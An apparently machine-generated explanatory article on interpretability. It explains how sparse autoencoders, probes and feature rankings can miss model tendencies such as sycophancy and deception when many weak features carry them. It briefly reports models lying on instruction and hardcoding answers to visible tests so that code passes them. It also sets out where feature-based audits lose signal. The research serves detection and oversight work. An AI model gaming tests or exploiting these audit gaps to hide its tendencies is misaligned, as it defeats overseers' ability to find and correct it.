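# Detecting dangerous model tendencies carried by many weak features

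## Features, sparse autoencoders and what it means for a tendency to be diffuse

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the numbers inside it. Much recent work on large language models looks for features, which are internal signals that each stand for one thing, such as French text, the Golden Gate Bridge or a security flaw in code. Safety researchers would also like to find the features behind tendencies, meaning dispositions that show up across many situations, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes. If a tendency has one or two strong features, researchers can find them, monitor them and weaken them. But if it rests on hundreds or thousands of features that each contribute a little, a search for strong features can miss it. Geneticists faced much the same problem with traits such as height, and have developed statistical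 methods for it.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer of the model each token has its own vector of numbers, called an activation, usually a few thousand entries long. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the picture of these vectors that most of the field now works with. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the activation h is a sum,

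h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. The classic illustration comes from word vectors: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen".

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to compress five features into two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was usually absent, it represented more of them by letting their directions overlap.

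*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which two features, each present with probability p, share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A nonlinear readout treats a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. It fails only when both features are present and cancel, which happens with probability p². It recovers 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 99 per cent when p is 0.01 and zero when p is 0.5. A purely linear readout recovers half the variance for any p.

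Superposition works well only while few features are active together. When one feature is active, every feature with an overlapping direction appears slightly active too. This interference makes it harder to detect a tendency carried by many faint features, because interference also produces many faint readings.

### The sparse autoencoder

In a trained model nobody knows the directions beforehand. The usual tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network with one hidden layer that researchers train on a very large sample of activations from one place in the model. It has two steps:

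z = ReLU(Uh + b) (the encoder)

ĥ = Dz + c (the decoder)

The encoder multiplies the activation h by a matrix U, adds a bias b and sets every negative result to zero (the ReLU function). The output z is a long list of numbers, mostly zeros. The decoder computes an approximation ĥ of the activation by adding up the columns of a matrix D, each weighted by its number in z, plus a constant c. Each column of D is a direction, and together the columns form the dictionary. Many papers call the dictionary's entries "latents" to avoid presuming that they match the features the model uses. Here "feature" means a dictionary entry, which may not match a feature the model uses.

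The dictionary has many more features than the activation has entries. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) released SAEs for seven models, and the one for a model with 4,096-entry activations has about 65,000 features per layer. With that many features, there are infinitely many ways to write the same activation as a sum, so training needs a rule for choosing among them. That rule is sparsity, which has two common versions.

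Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used an L1 penalty. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows with the total activity in z, and the constant λ sets how much error to accept in exchange for a sparser z. Cunningham and colleagues also fixed the length of every dictionary direction. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the numbers in z, without making z any sparser.

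Top-K enforces sparsity more directly, by keeping the K largest entries of z at each token and setting the others to zero. *Qwen-Scope* uses a K of 50 or 100, so more than 99.8 per cent of a 65,000-entry dictionary is inactive on any given token.

Either way, the method assumes that only a few features matter at any one moment. That seems reasonable for subject matter, since a sentence is rarely about many things at once, but it is less obviously reasonable for a disposition.

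### Measuring a tendency and giving it a direction

To measure sycophancy, experimenters ask the model a factual question, then ask it again with an added line in which the user claims to believe a wrong answer. The sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers that switch to the user's error. Deception is harder to define because a false statement may be an ordinary mistake. A test for it needs independent evidence that the model has the right information, such as a correct answer to the same question under a neutral prompt. It also needs a false answer in a setting that gives the model some reason to answer falsely. Both definitions cover only behaviour, so they apply whether or not the model intends anything. Two test sets for the same named tendency can also measure rather different things.

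To connect such behaviour with activations, researchers build contrastive pairs, which are matched prompts or answers that differ, as nearly as possible, only in whether the tendency is present. *Qwen-Scope* describes the standard way to use contrasting examples with an SAE, in which researchers run both groups through the encoder, average each feature's activity within each group, and subtract one average from the other. The features with the largest differences become candidates for further work, and the rest are usually ignored. This is harmless when a tendency has a few strong features, but when it has a thousand weak ones, nearly all of them are discarded.

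A probe is trained on the same examples but does not use the dictionary. It is a simple classifier, usually of the form w·h + b, fit so that its score separates activations with the tendency from those without it. It can combine weak evidence from every coordinate of the activation, and its success does not depend on how many dictionary features align with w. However, as Shi and colleagues stress, a working probe shows that information is present in the activation but does not show whether the model uses it. A linear probe can read many properties of the input even from networks with random, untrained weights.

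A steering vector is a direction d that an experimenter adds to the activation h while the model runs, giving h′ = h + αd, where α sets the strength. The direction may be a single SAE feature or the difference between the average activations of the two halves of a set of contrastive pairs. If behaviour shifts as α changes, the direction has a causal effect, which a probe alone cannot establish. The effect is often inconsistent, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that directions can drift from one layer or language to another.

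Probes and steering vectors both reduce a tendency to a single direction, d. A sycophancy probe or steering vector can therefore succeed whether the dictionary has one feature for sycophancy or two thousand that each capture part of it and sum to a vector along d.

### Concentrated and diffuse, in numbers

Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features. For each feature j, let βⱼ be the change in the sycophancy score when an experimenter raises that feature by a standard step. The list of all the βⱼ is the effect vector of the tendency. Here are two invented effect vectors of the same length.

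| | Concentrated | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| Features with any effect | 3 | 1,000 |
| Size of each effect | 0.577 | 0.032 |
| Length of the effect vector | 1 | 1 |
| Share of squared length in the three largest entries | 100% | 0.3% |
| Features needed for half the squared length | 2 | 500 |
| Sum of the entries | 1.7 | 31.6 |

A tendency is concentrated when a few features of a given dictionary carry most of its effect, and diffuse when many features each carry a small part. For example, switching off the top three features could remove a concentrated tendency but would barely change a diffuse one.

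Measurement error widens the gap. Suppose each βⱼ has a standard error of 0.05. The three large effects are then more than eleven standard errors above zero and easy to detect, while each of the thousand small ones is smaller than its standard error. Among 16,384 readings, the largest value produced by chance alone will usually be about 0.2, six times the size of any real effect in the diffuse case, so a list sorted by size would begin with noise.

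The sparsity rules also affect the two patterns differently. Suppose an activation contains a component whose coefficients follow one pattern or the other along orthogonal dictionary directions. Both components have the same length, so omitting either adds the same reconstruction error. Representing the diffuse one in full incurs an L1 penalty eighteen times as large (31.6 against 1.7), and a Top-K encoder with K at 100 cannot represent it in full on a single token. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves this intuition for a simplified model. A tendency can still be diffuse in a Top-K dictionary, because different prompts may activate different small groups of features, and the total over many prompts can reach the thousands.

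A real tendency may be neither fully concentrated nor fully diffuse. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that, for each of five steering vectors, between 48 and 113 of 16,384 features account for half the squared length. However, a feature's share of a vector's length can differ from its share of the vector's effect on behaviour.

### Spread over neurons, and features that are nearly always on

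Interpretability researchers have long complained that networks spread their concepts out, usually meaning over neurons. A neuron is a single coordinate of an activation, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. But a concept can involve every neuron in a layer and still be one clean direction, as Shi and colleagues show with a rotation. If two features each sit on their own neuron, rotating the whole arrangement by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. The two feature directions are still at right angles, and rotating back restores the original exactly.

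SAEs are designed to find such directions. Cunningham and colleagues found a dictionary feature that responds almost only to apostrophes, whereas the single coordinate that best tracked apostrophes carried different information at different levels of activity. A tendency that looks scattered across many neurons may therefore be captured by a few features.

The term "dense latents" can also cause confusion. It refers to SAE features that fire very often, which Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) define in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* as on more than 10 per cent of tokens. To test whether these features are an accident of SAE training, they removed the subspace that the dense features span from the activations of one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B model, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense features than the original, and far fewer than an SAE from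 a comparison run that removed an equal number of ordinary features. The density therefore seems to come from the model. Many dense features form pairs that point in opposite directions, and some have recognisable functions, such as tracking position in a sentence or promoting words that start with a certain letter.

Density is how often one feature fires, and diffuseness is how many features share an effect. Dense features can have a concentrated effect. Sun and colleagues found a single pair of them whose removal noticeably lowered the uncertainty of the model's predictions. A diffuse tendency could also be carried by features that are not dense, such as a thousand features that each fire on one token in ten thousand. Sun and colleagues list no kind of dense feature for sycophancy or deception, though one might expect a dense feature to carry a concentrated tendency, since a disposition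 has to operate across many situations.

### Diffuse relative to which dictionary?

The definitions above need the phrase "of a given dictionary" because the same direction can be concentrated in one dictionary and diffuse in another, with no change in the model or its behaviour. If we append a steering vector d for sycophancy to the dictionary as one more column, d can be written with a single entry, which is as concentrated as possible. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, we can also choose perpendicular axes along which d has a thousand equal coordinates of 0.032.

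This matters in practice because trained dictionaries differ. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Braun and colleagues compared two kinds of SAE. The SAE trained in the ordinary way, to reconstruct activations, used 593 features for a cluster around a single direction of high variance, while the one trained to preserve the model's output and its later activations used two. Someone counting features would call that direction diffuse in the first dictionary and concentrated in the second.

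Splitting can also happen when the underlying features have no finer parts. In a synthetic test by Makelov and colleagues, which the same survey describes, the data had exactly two underlying features. Over a wide range of penalties, a random dictionary of 1,000 entries scored better on the SAE's training objective than the best dictionary of two entries. A wider dictionary may therefore make a tendency look more diffuse even though the model hasn't changed.

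Plascencia (2026) ran a harsher test in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, training 200 SAEs under fixed conditions on data generated from 256 known features in 64 dimensions. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but none of the SAEs recovered all the features. For a typical true feature, the closest learned direction had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0.95 was his threshold for recovery. (His "diffuse phase" refers to this training outcome, not to diffuse tendencies.) He used plain L1 SAEs, and other synthetic studies have found better recovery in easier settings, so the result may not hold for every dictionary. It does show that good reconstruction can't be taken as a sign that an SAE has learned the right features.

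There is some evidence that dictionaries are not arbitrary, even if they are not unique. Shi and colleagues also report that when Leask and colleagues compared two dictionaries trained from different random starting points, 94 per cent of the features in one had a fairly close counterpart in the other.

Calling a tendency "diffuse" is still meaningful, even though any tendency with a direction d is concentrated in a dictionary that contains d. Someone can add d to a dictionary only after suspecting the tendency, collecting examples of it and computing d. An auditor looking for tendencies that nobody has labelled has to use whatever dictionary training produced, which may or may not have an entry for the tendency. The auditor can also repeat the count with other widths, sparsity rules and starting points. A tendency that is diffuse in a single dictionary may only reflect how that dictionary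 turned out, but one that stays diffuse in all of them is evidence about the model.

### The weak and strong forms of the linear representation hypothesis

The expectation that a tendency will have its own feature comes from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions. Lewis Smith (2024) pointed out in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* that people use "linear representation hypothesis" for two very different claims. The weak claim is that some or many of the features networks use correspond to directions in activation space, and the strong claim is that all or the vast majority do.

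Only the strong form gives any general assurance about tendencies, because the weak form could be true of places, languages and programming errors but false of sycophancy. If a researcher has found ten million features and no sign of a deception feature, the strong form implies that either the model has no such feature or the dictionary missed it, while the weak form supports very little. However, the strong form covers only features that the network uses, so applying it to a tendency also requires assuming that the tendency is a variable in the network's computation rather than a pattern that an observer sees in its outputs.

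Smith's main argument is against that assumption. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he distinguishes explicit from tacit representation. A chess program might look up a stored rule for how knights move, or it might have a collection of circuits and rules of thumb that together produce legal knight moves, without storing the rule anywhere. Similarly, many animals pursue reproductive success effectively through a large number of separate behaviours, without necessarily representing that goal. If a model's sycophancy were like this, it would be the sum of many local habits, and no search for a single sycophancy feature could succeed.

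*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects the published counterexamples to the strong form. Some language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle, and certain older recurrent networks encode a token's position in concentric layers. These cases show that the hypothesis doesn't hold for all features, but they have little bearing on dispositions, since a circle is compact, with only two dimensions, rather than diffuse. Smith nevertheless wrote in a later review of his essay that he should have called the strong hypothesis wrong outright.

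The survey by Lee and colleagues lists reported directions for sycophancy and deception in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and for sycophancy in two smaller open models. These findings support the weak form for the tendencies that matter here. Lee and colleagues warn against generalising from such findings, because a result for one model does not carry over to the next, and studies that use the same word for a feature often define it with different data. The existence of a direction also does not show how much of the behaviour depends on it.

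### The parallel with genetics

Genetics already has terms for traits with many small causes. A variant is a place in the genome where people differ, often by a single letter of DNA, and a trait is any measurable characteristic, such as height or the presence of a disease. An association study measures many variants, often millions, in a large number of people and tests each one separately for a statistical link with the trait. Some traits, such as Huntington's disease, come from a change in a single gene. Height has thousands of contributing variants, most of which shift it by a few millimetres or less, and geneticists call such traits polygenic. Early association studies of height found only a handful of these variants because the others were too weak to detect in samples of that size. If features correspond to variants, tendencies to traits and prompts to people, then comparing SAE features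 one by one across contrastive pairs is an association study, and a diffuse tendency is a polygenic trait. The analogy is weakest for dictionaries, because geneticists everywhere use essentially the same map of DNA positions, while every SAE has its own. A person's DNA is also in place before the trait develops, whereas a model's activations depend on the prompt, which can change the features and the behaviour at the same time.

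## How sparse methods lose a diffuse signal

Suppose an auditor looks for the features behind sycophancy by encoding contrasting answers with an SAE, ranking the features by how much their activations differ between the answers, keeping the top hundred or so, and reading a short description of each. Each step can lose part of a diffuse tendency's signal. The procedure also misses whatever part of the activation the SAE fails to reconstruct.

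### Small coefficients fall below the threshold

The loss at the encoding step has an exact form in a simple model from *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*. An activation from a text that shows some behaviour is

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is a single direction that is present whenever the behaviour is, such as the direction for the word "wait" in a reasoning trace, and a is its strength. The vector g represents everything else about the behaviour. It is spread over k − 1 further directions, all at right angles to v₁ and to each other, and its coordinates are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1/(k − 1). The squared length of b·g therefore averages b² for any k, so adding directions spreads the signal more thinly without weakening it overall.

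The dictionary W contains exactly these k directions, and the code z minimises

‖h − Wz‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₖ|)

Because the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the problem splits into k separate ones. If x is the coordinate of h along one direction, the task is to choose the z that minimises (x − z)² + λ|z|. For positive z, the slope of this expression is 2(z − x) + λ, which is zero at z = x − λ/2. If x is between 0 and λ/2, that point is negative, so the best choice is z = 0. Negative values of x work the same way with the signs reversed. The optimal code therefore applies what statisticians call soft thresholding, which sets to zero any coordinate with an absolute value below λ/2 and moves the others towards zero by λ/2.

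The cue has only one coordinate, so it survives as a − λ/2. The coordinates of the spread-out part have a typical size of b/√(k − 1), which sinks below the threshold as k grows. Let u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b), which is the threshold divided by that typical size. The average share of the spread-out part's energy (its squared length) that the code keeps is then

2[(1 + u²)(1 − Φ(u)) − u·φ(u)]

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. The paper's Theorem 3.1 replaces this with a simpler upper bound, 2φ(u)/u, which makes it clear that the energy falls off exponentially as the number of directions grows. The table takes b = 1 and λ = 0.2, so the threshold is 0.1.

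| Directions sharing the signal | Typical size of a coordinate | u | Energy kept (exact) | Upper bound from the theorem | Coordinates that pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 41.9% | 141% (no constraint) | about 15 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1 | 15.1% | 48% | about 32 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 2 | 1.2% | 5.4% | about 18 |

A cue with a = 1 keeps 81 per cent (0.9²) of its energy in every row, but the spread-out part keeps only about 0.02 per cent when there are 1,000 directions.

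The paper has a counterpart for Top-K encoders. The share of the spread-out energy that they keep is at most

K/(k − 1) × (2 ln(2(k − 1)) + 2)

For a K of 50 and 10,000 directions, the bound is about 11 per cent, and the actual share for normally distributed coordinates is about 5 per cent. For 1,000 directions, the bound is 86 per cent and the actual share is about 28 per cent. These figures are generous because they assume that all 50 places go to the behaviour. In a real model, the topic, grammar and formatting of the text also take up places.

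The proof assumes that the dictionary is orthonormal, whereas the directions in a real one overlap. It also assumes that the variation is normal and that the penalty stays fixed as the signal spreads out. The theorem covers an ideal code for a dictionary that already contains the right directions, but not how an SAE learns them in training. The paper presents the model as motivation for its experiments, which seems appropriate given these limits.

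The theorem's most important assumption for tendencies is that g varies randomly from text to text and averages zero. If a tendency instead pushed every activation in the same direction, training could give that direction its own entry, and the tendency would be concentrated. The theorem better fits the kind of tendency Lewis Smith had in mind, a sum of many local habits, with different habits active on different prompts.

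In an intermediate case, a tendency adds a small constant push to many existing features. Soft thresholding removes this push except on tokens where something else has already lifted the feature above the threshold, so the feature's average output shifts by roughly the size of the push times the share of tokens on which the feature is active. For a feature that is active on one token in a thousand, the shift is about a thousandth of the push. That is far too small to see in one feature, but the shifts across many features could still add up.

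### Ranking by contrast puts cues first

If an SAE keeps cues and drops spread-out variation, the features that best separate two groups of text should be cue detectors. The researchers who proved the theorem tested this for reasoning in 22 configurations of model, layer, dataset and ranking rule, across six open-weight models. They compared worked solutions containing explicit reasoning with ordinary web text, using 1,000 samples of each. They scored features by Cohen's d, which is the difference between a feature's average activity in the two groups divided by its standard deviation within the groups, and kept the top 100. In the main configurations, these features had an average d between 0.68 and 1.04, so they did separate the two kinds of text.

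The researchers then found the tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into web text that contained no reasoning. In the 14 main configurations, between 45 and 90 per cent of the selected features became significantly more active. In additional tests on two Gemma 2 models, the lowest figure was 43 per cent. These percentages use the strongest result from several ways of inserting tokens and include effects as small as d = 0.2. In the main configurations, between 23 and 66 per cent of the features showed large effects (d of at least 0.8).

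For the features that did not respond to inserted tokens, the team used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to propose what each feature detects and write counterexamples. Some were texts without reasoning that strongly activated the feature, and others were paraphrases of reasoning that barely activated it. None of the 248 features tested from the main configurations met the team's criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to formal, textbook-like phrasing. The criteria required a feature to stay stable under any paraphrase that preserved the reasoning, so a feature could fail them and still carry some information about reasoning.

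A small steering study added little evidence. The team strengthened each of one model's top three features in turn and tested the model on two sets of hard questions. Strengthening the features never improved the model's scores, which went from 26.7 per cent to 20.0, 10.0 and 26.7 per cent on a mathematics competition, and from 37.9 per cent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 per cent on graduate-level science questions. But the competition has only 30 problems, and the team steered at twice each feature's maximum activity, which may disrupt a model whatever the feature represents.

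These experiments show that contrast often selects cues. The paper leaves open whether reasoning itself is spread over many features, represented nonlinearly, or mixed with cues inside single features. Applying the result to sycophancy or deception is also an inference. It is plausible for sycophancy, because sycophantic answers also have stock phrases, such as "you're right" and "good point", and a feature for those phrases could rank first while the disposition to give way was represented elsewhere. Deception may have fewer stock phrases, in which case the ranking would have fewer cues to select.

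### The cut at k

After ranking, the auditor has to decide how many features to keep. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, examined this choice for steering vectors that combine many features. Their tasks were making text less toxic, changing its sentiment and resolving conflicts between a model's memory and the text in its prompt. They used four common scoring rules and varied k, the number of features kept, from 100 to 1,500. As k increased, success usually rose quickly and then levelled off or fell.

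They also kept the top 50 features and filled the other 50 places at random from those ranked just below. Some of the 32 random sets steered better than the plain top 100. This is weak evidence on its own, since the best of 32 noisy attempts will often beat a single one. The team got more informative evidence by training a linear probe for each task and measuring how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's. The match fell steeply with rank, but several low-ranked features matched well. Liu and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar entries. These entries may score very differently even if they would steer the model about equally well.

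Liu and colleagues take fewer features from the top of the list and fill the remaining places with those features' nearest neighbours, measured by the angle between directions. The gains were mostly modest. On Llama 2 7B, the success rate for detoxification rose from 80.8 to 85.3 per cent under one scoring rule, while the same change on Gemma 2 2B made almost no difference (73.77 against 73.79). Selecting ten times as many features instead made steering worse under all four scoring rules, by between one and four percentage points. Further down the list, features with no effect or the wrong effect evidently outweigh the useful ones. So a method for diffuse tendencies has to include weak features without giving them the full weight of their raw scores.

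How features are ranked matters as well as how many are kept. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer factual statements deceptively. They ranked the same 16,384 features first by how closely each feature's direction aligned with a truth probe, then by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to the feature. The two top-200 lists shared only 22 features, though chance would give two or three. Switching off features on both lists changed the model's answer in 13 to 27 per cent of cases, depending on how many were removed. Switching off features only on the probe's list changed 6 per cent of answers, and switching off random features changed 1 per cent. The gap narrowed to 12 against 8.5 per cent when the team ranked features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. An auditor who keeps only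 the features closest to a probe may therefore discard most of those that affect the model's answers.

### What a label leaves out

A language model usually writes a feature's label after seeing the texts on which the feature is most active. Even accurate labels can mislead when a tendency is diffuse. In the detoxification task, for example, the five highest-ranked features on Gemma 2 2B under one of the scoring rules had labels about creativity in the arts, differing values in relationships, medical test results, strong frustration or anger, and vulgar sexual language. Only the last two sound relevant. The other three may be noise, or they may have small effects on toxicity that are missing from their labels, and a reader can't tell which from the labels alone.

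*Absorption.* Some labels describe what a feature detects but omit its exceptions. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a feature in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary that activated on words starting with S and seemed to detect them reliably. It did not activate on the word "short", although a linear probe could read the first letter there and the model could spell the word. A separate feature for "short" activated instead. Its direction contained a small component of "starts with S", and it activated strongly enough to supply about as much of that signal as the main feature normally would. When the team removed this component from the "short" feature, switching that feature off no longer had much effect on the model's spelling.

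The sparsity rule causes this. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so an accurate code would need two active features, one for the word and one for its first letter. The SAE gets the same reconstruction with one by folding the general feature into the specific one. The team found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly released ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. They warn that it makes features unreliable for tracking behaviours such as deception. Their experiments tested spelling, where the right answer is easy to check, so the rates can't be assumed to hold for tendencies. But the mechanism requires only that one feature always accompanies another. If a model had a general feature for telling the user what they want to hear, a narrower feature for flattering a user's poetry could absorb it, and the general feature would then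 not activate on that flattery.

*Hedging.* An SAE with too few entries can mix features that occur together into one entry. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrated this with a dictionary of a single entry. The data had two features, and the second appeared only with the first, in a fifth of the cases where the first appeared. Ideally the entry would have represented only the first feature, but it also included a component of the second, about a quarter as large, because that reduced the average reconstruction error. A stronger sparsity penalty did not help, because mixing in the second feature did not make the entry active more often.

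Researchers tested for hedging in language models by adding 64 entries to trained SAEs, continuing the training and measuring how far the old directions moved along the new ones. More movement than random directions would produce indicates hedging, meaning that the old entries had been holding pieces of the newly separated features. The movement was largest in dictionaries with up to about 4,000 entries and fell as the dictionaries grew, but it had not reached zero at 65,536 entries, the largest size tested. A dictionary could therefore make a weak tendency diffuse by splitting it among the entries for things it tends to occur with, if the tendency has no entry of its own. Sycophancy, for example, might be split among entries for praise, apologies and statements of opinion, and their labels would not mention it.

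A concept that forms a curve can be compact in activation space and still be spread across many SAE features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts whose values form a smooth curve or surface (a manifold), such as temperatures, colours and years. They name three ways an SAE could represent such a shape. It could use a few features that together span the shape (capture), a separate feature for each small region of it (shattering), or a larger set of partly overlapping features (dilution).

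Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and on average found dilution. Reconstruction of each shape kept improving well after the number of features had passed the number of dimensions the shape occupies. Among the features for calendar years, some were active on years with the same last digit, while others marked the decade. Goodfire's summary of the work, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, gives the example of two features on the temperature curve, one labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and the other given a label about extreme heat. Both labels are right, but a reader couldn't tell from either one that the model has a continuous scale of temperature.

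Grouping features can partly recover the scale. Bhalla and colleagues fit a statistical model to the pattern of which features are active together, then clustered features that strongly encourage or exclude one another. This recovered temperature, colour and political bias without labels, as well as a scale of scientific uncertainty that nobody had been looking for. The angle between features' directions was a poor guide to which ones belonged together, which may partly explain why Liu and colleagues' neighbour method brought only modest gains. However, that comparison covered only nine features from three concepts. Bhalla and colleagues also call grouping after the fact a workaround, because many features respond to several things. They did not study sycophancy or deception. A disposition that comes in degrees could have this kind of geometry, but this has yet to be tested.

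### Signal left in the reconstruction error

An auditor who looks only at features ignores the reconstruction error. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how much of this error is random by trying to predict it from the original activation with a linear formula, using SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Random error would have been unpredictable, but the formula explained 15 to 72 per cent of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. They concluded that the SAEs mostly fail to learn large subspaces of the activation.

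Soft thresholding would produce this kind of linearly predictable error. If a coordinate is always below the threshold, the SAE drops it, and the error along that direction equals the coordinate itself, which is a linear function of the activation. A diffuse signal that the encoder had dropped would therefore leave such an error, but so would an ordinary feature too rare for the dictionary to have learned, so the finding is consistent with diffuse signals but doesn't establish them. Engels and colleagues also cite earlier work by Gao and colleagues, who found that error falls towards a constant rather than zero as SAEs grow, and speculated that activations contain components with a denser structure than SAE features can express.

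Tiwari and colleagues measured this loss for one kind of cheating, in which some models asked to write code hardcode the answers to the tests they can see, so that the code fails on hidden tests. The team trained a probe to detect such code from the activations of Qwen3 8B, then split the probe's score into the part from the SAE's reconstruction and the part from its error. The reconstruction accounted for 26 per cent of the score and the error for 74 per cent, so even a perfect analysis of the SAE's features would have only about a quarter of that probe's signal to work with. This result covers one probe on one model, and the loss could just as easily come from an SAE that suits code poorly as from a diffuse tendency.

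### Would a larger or better dictionary recover it?

One objection is that today's dictionaries are too small or badly trained, and that better ones will recover the missing signal. Wider dictionaries do reduce hedging. They also shrink the linearly predictable part of the error, presumably because the new entries pick up features that were missing.

But absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises earlier work in which many of the additional entries in larger dictionaries were narrower versions of existing features rather than new concepts. This makes a diffuse tendency harder to detect, since splitting a feature with a modest effect into ten gives ten weaker effects. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, reduce absorption, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that the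 narrow inner dictionaries suffer more from hedging.

Larger dictionaries reduce the rest of the error even less. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the part that the linear formula could not predict stayed about constant as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features was fixed. It shrank when more features were active at once. Their extrapolation also left some linearly predictable error even at very large widths. Replacing the encoder with a slower, more exact search for the best code cut the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. Small and large SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens badly.

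Changing the training data looks more promising. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained only on clinical text. The specialised SAEs left a smaller error with less linear structure in it, so some of what the general ones missed was learnable. The earlier comparison of 593 features with two for the same cluster suggests that the training objective matters too. For tendencies, the equivalent of clinical text would be a large body of text in which the model is being sycophantic or deceptive. Researchers would have to suspect a tendency before collecting such text, so this approach is more useful for studying known tendencies than for discovering unknown ones.

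The best evidence that SAEs keep more than the losses above suggest comes from probes trained on all the features at once. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained lie detectors for Gemma 2 27B on the full set of SAE features and on the original activations, and the two did about equally well. Tiwari and colleagues, whose probe lost three quarters of its score, ran a different test. They took a probe fit to the original activations and measured how much of its score passed through the SAE, whereas Moustafa and colleagues fit a new probe to the features, which could draw on any trace of lying left in any of them. Their detectors did not generalise well, however. On another model, a linear probe trained on one set of lies and tested on four others had an average AUROC of 0.47 (the chance that it scores a random lie above a random honest answer; guessing gives 0.5). The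 features and the activations may therefore have done equally well partly because neither supports a detector that transfers. Still, if the result holds for stronger detectors, much of what the auditor misses is in the features that she ranked too low to read.

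## How concentrated known tendencies are in current models

Few studies have measured how much of a real tendency lies that far down the ranking. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 give relevant figures, although most aimed to steer or explain a behaviour. Some count SAE features, while others count the model's own components or whole layers.

### Five agent traits in a dictionary of 16,384 features

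The most direct counts come from *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, in which Jia Qing Yap studied Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. Yap trained nine Top-K SAEs on the model and looked for five traits that matter when a model works as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools such as web search. The traits were autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration (roughly, willingness to try new approaches and widen the task) and deference.

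For each trait, Yap wrote about 300 contrastive pairs of prompts, encoded them with the SAEs, and chose the SAE that best separated the pairs. Yap then trained a ridge probe, which is a linear probe with a penalty on large weights, on that SAE's features. The steering vector is the sum of the features' directions, each multiplied by its weight in the probe. The table shows how many features account for a given share of each vector's squared length.

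| | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | Probe R² | Steering effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 48 | 147 | 228 | 315 | 0.865 | 1.00 |
| Deference | 70 | 216 | 340 | 453 | 0.737 | 0.75 |
| Persistence | 77 | 227 | 339 | 439 | 0.561 | 0.25 (not significant) |
| Risk calibration | 83 | 257 | 403 | 529 | 0.795 | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Tool-use eagerness | 113 | 316 | 462 | 595 | 0.792 | 0.62 |
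| *1,000 random weights* | *124* | *316* | *445* | *553* | | |

R² is the share of the variation in the labels (trait encouraged or discouraged) that the probe predicts on held-out pairs. The steering effect is the change in the number of tool calls, excluding questions to the user, when the vector is added at twice its original length. The last row is a calculation for comparison, using a vector in which 1,000 features have weights drawn at random from a normal distribution and the other 15,384 have weights of zero.

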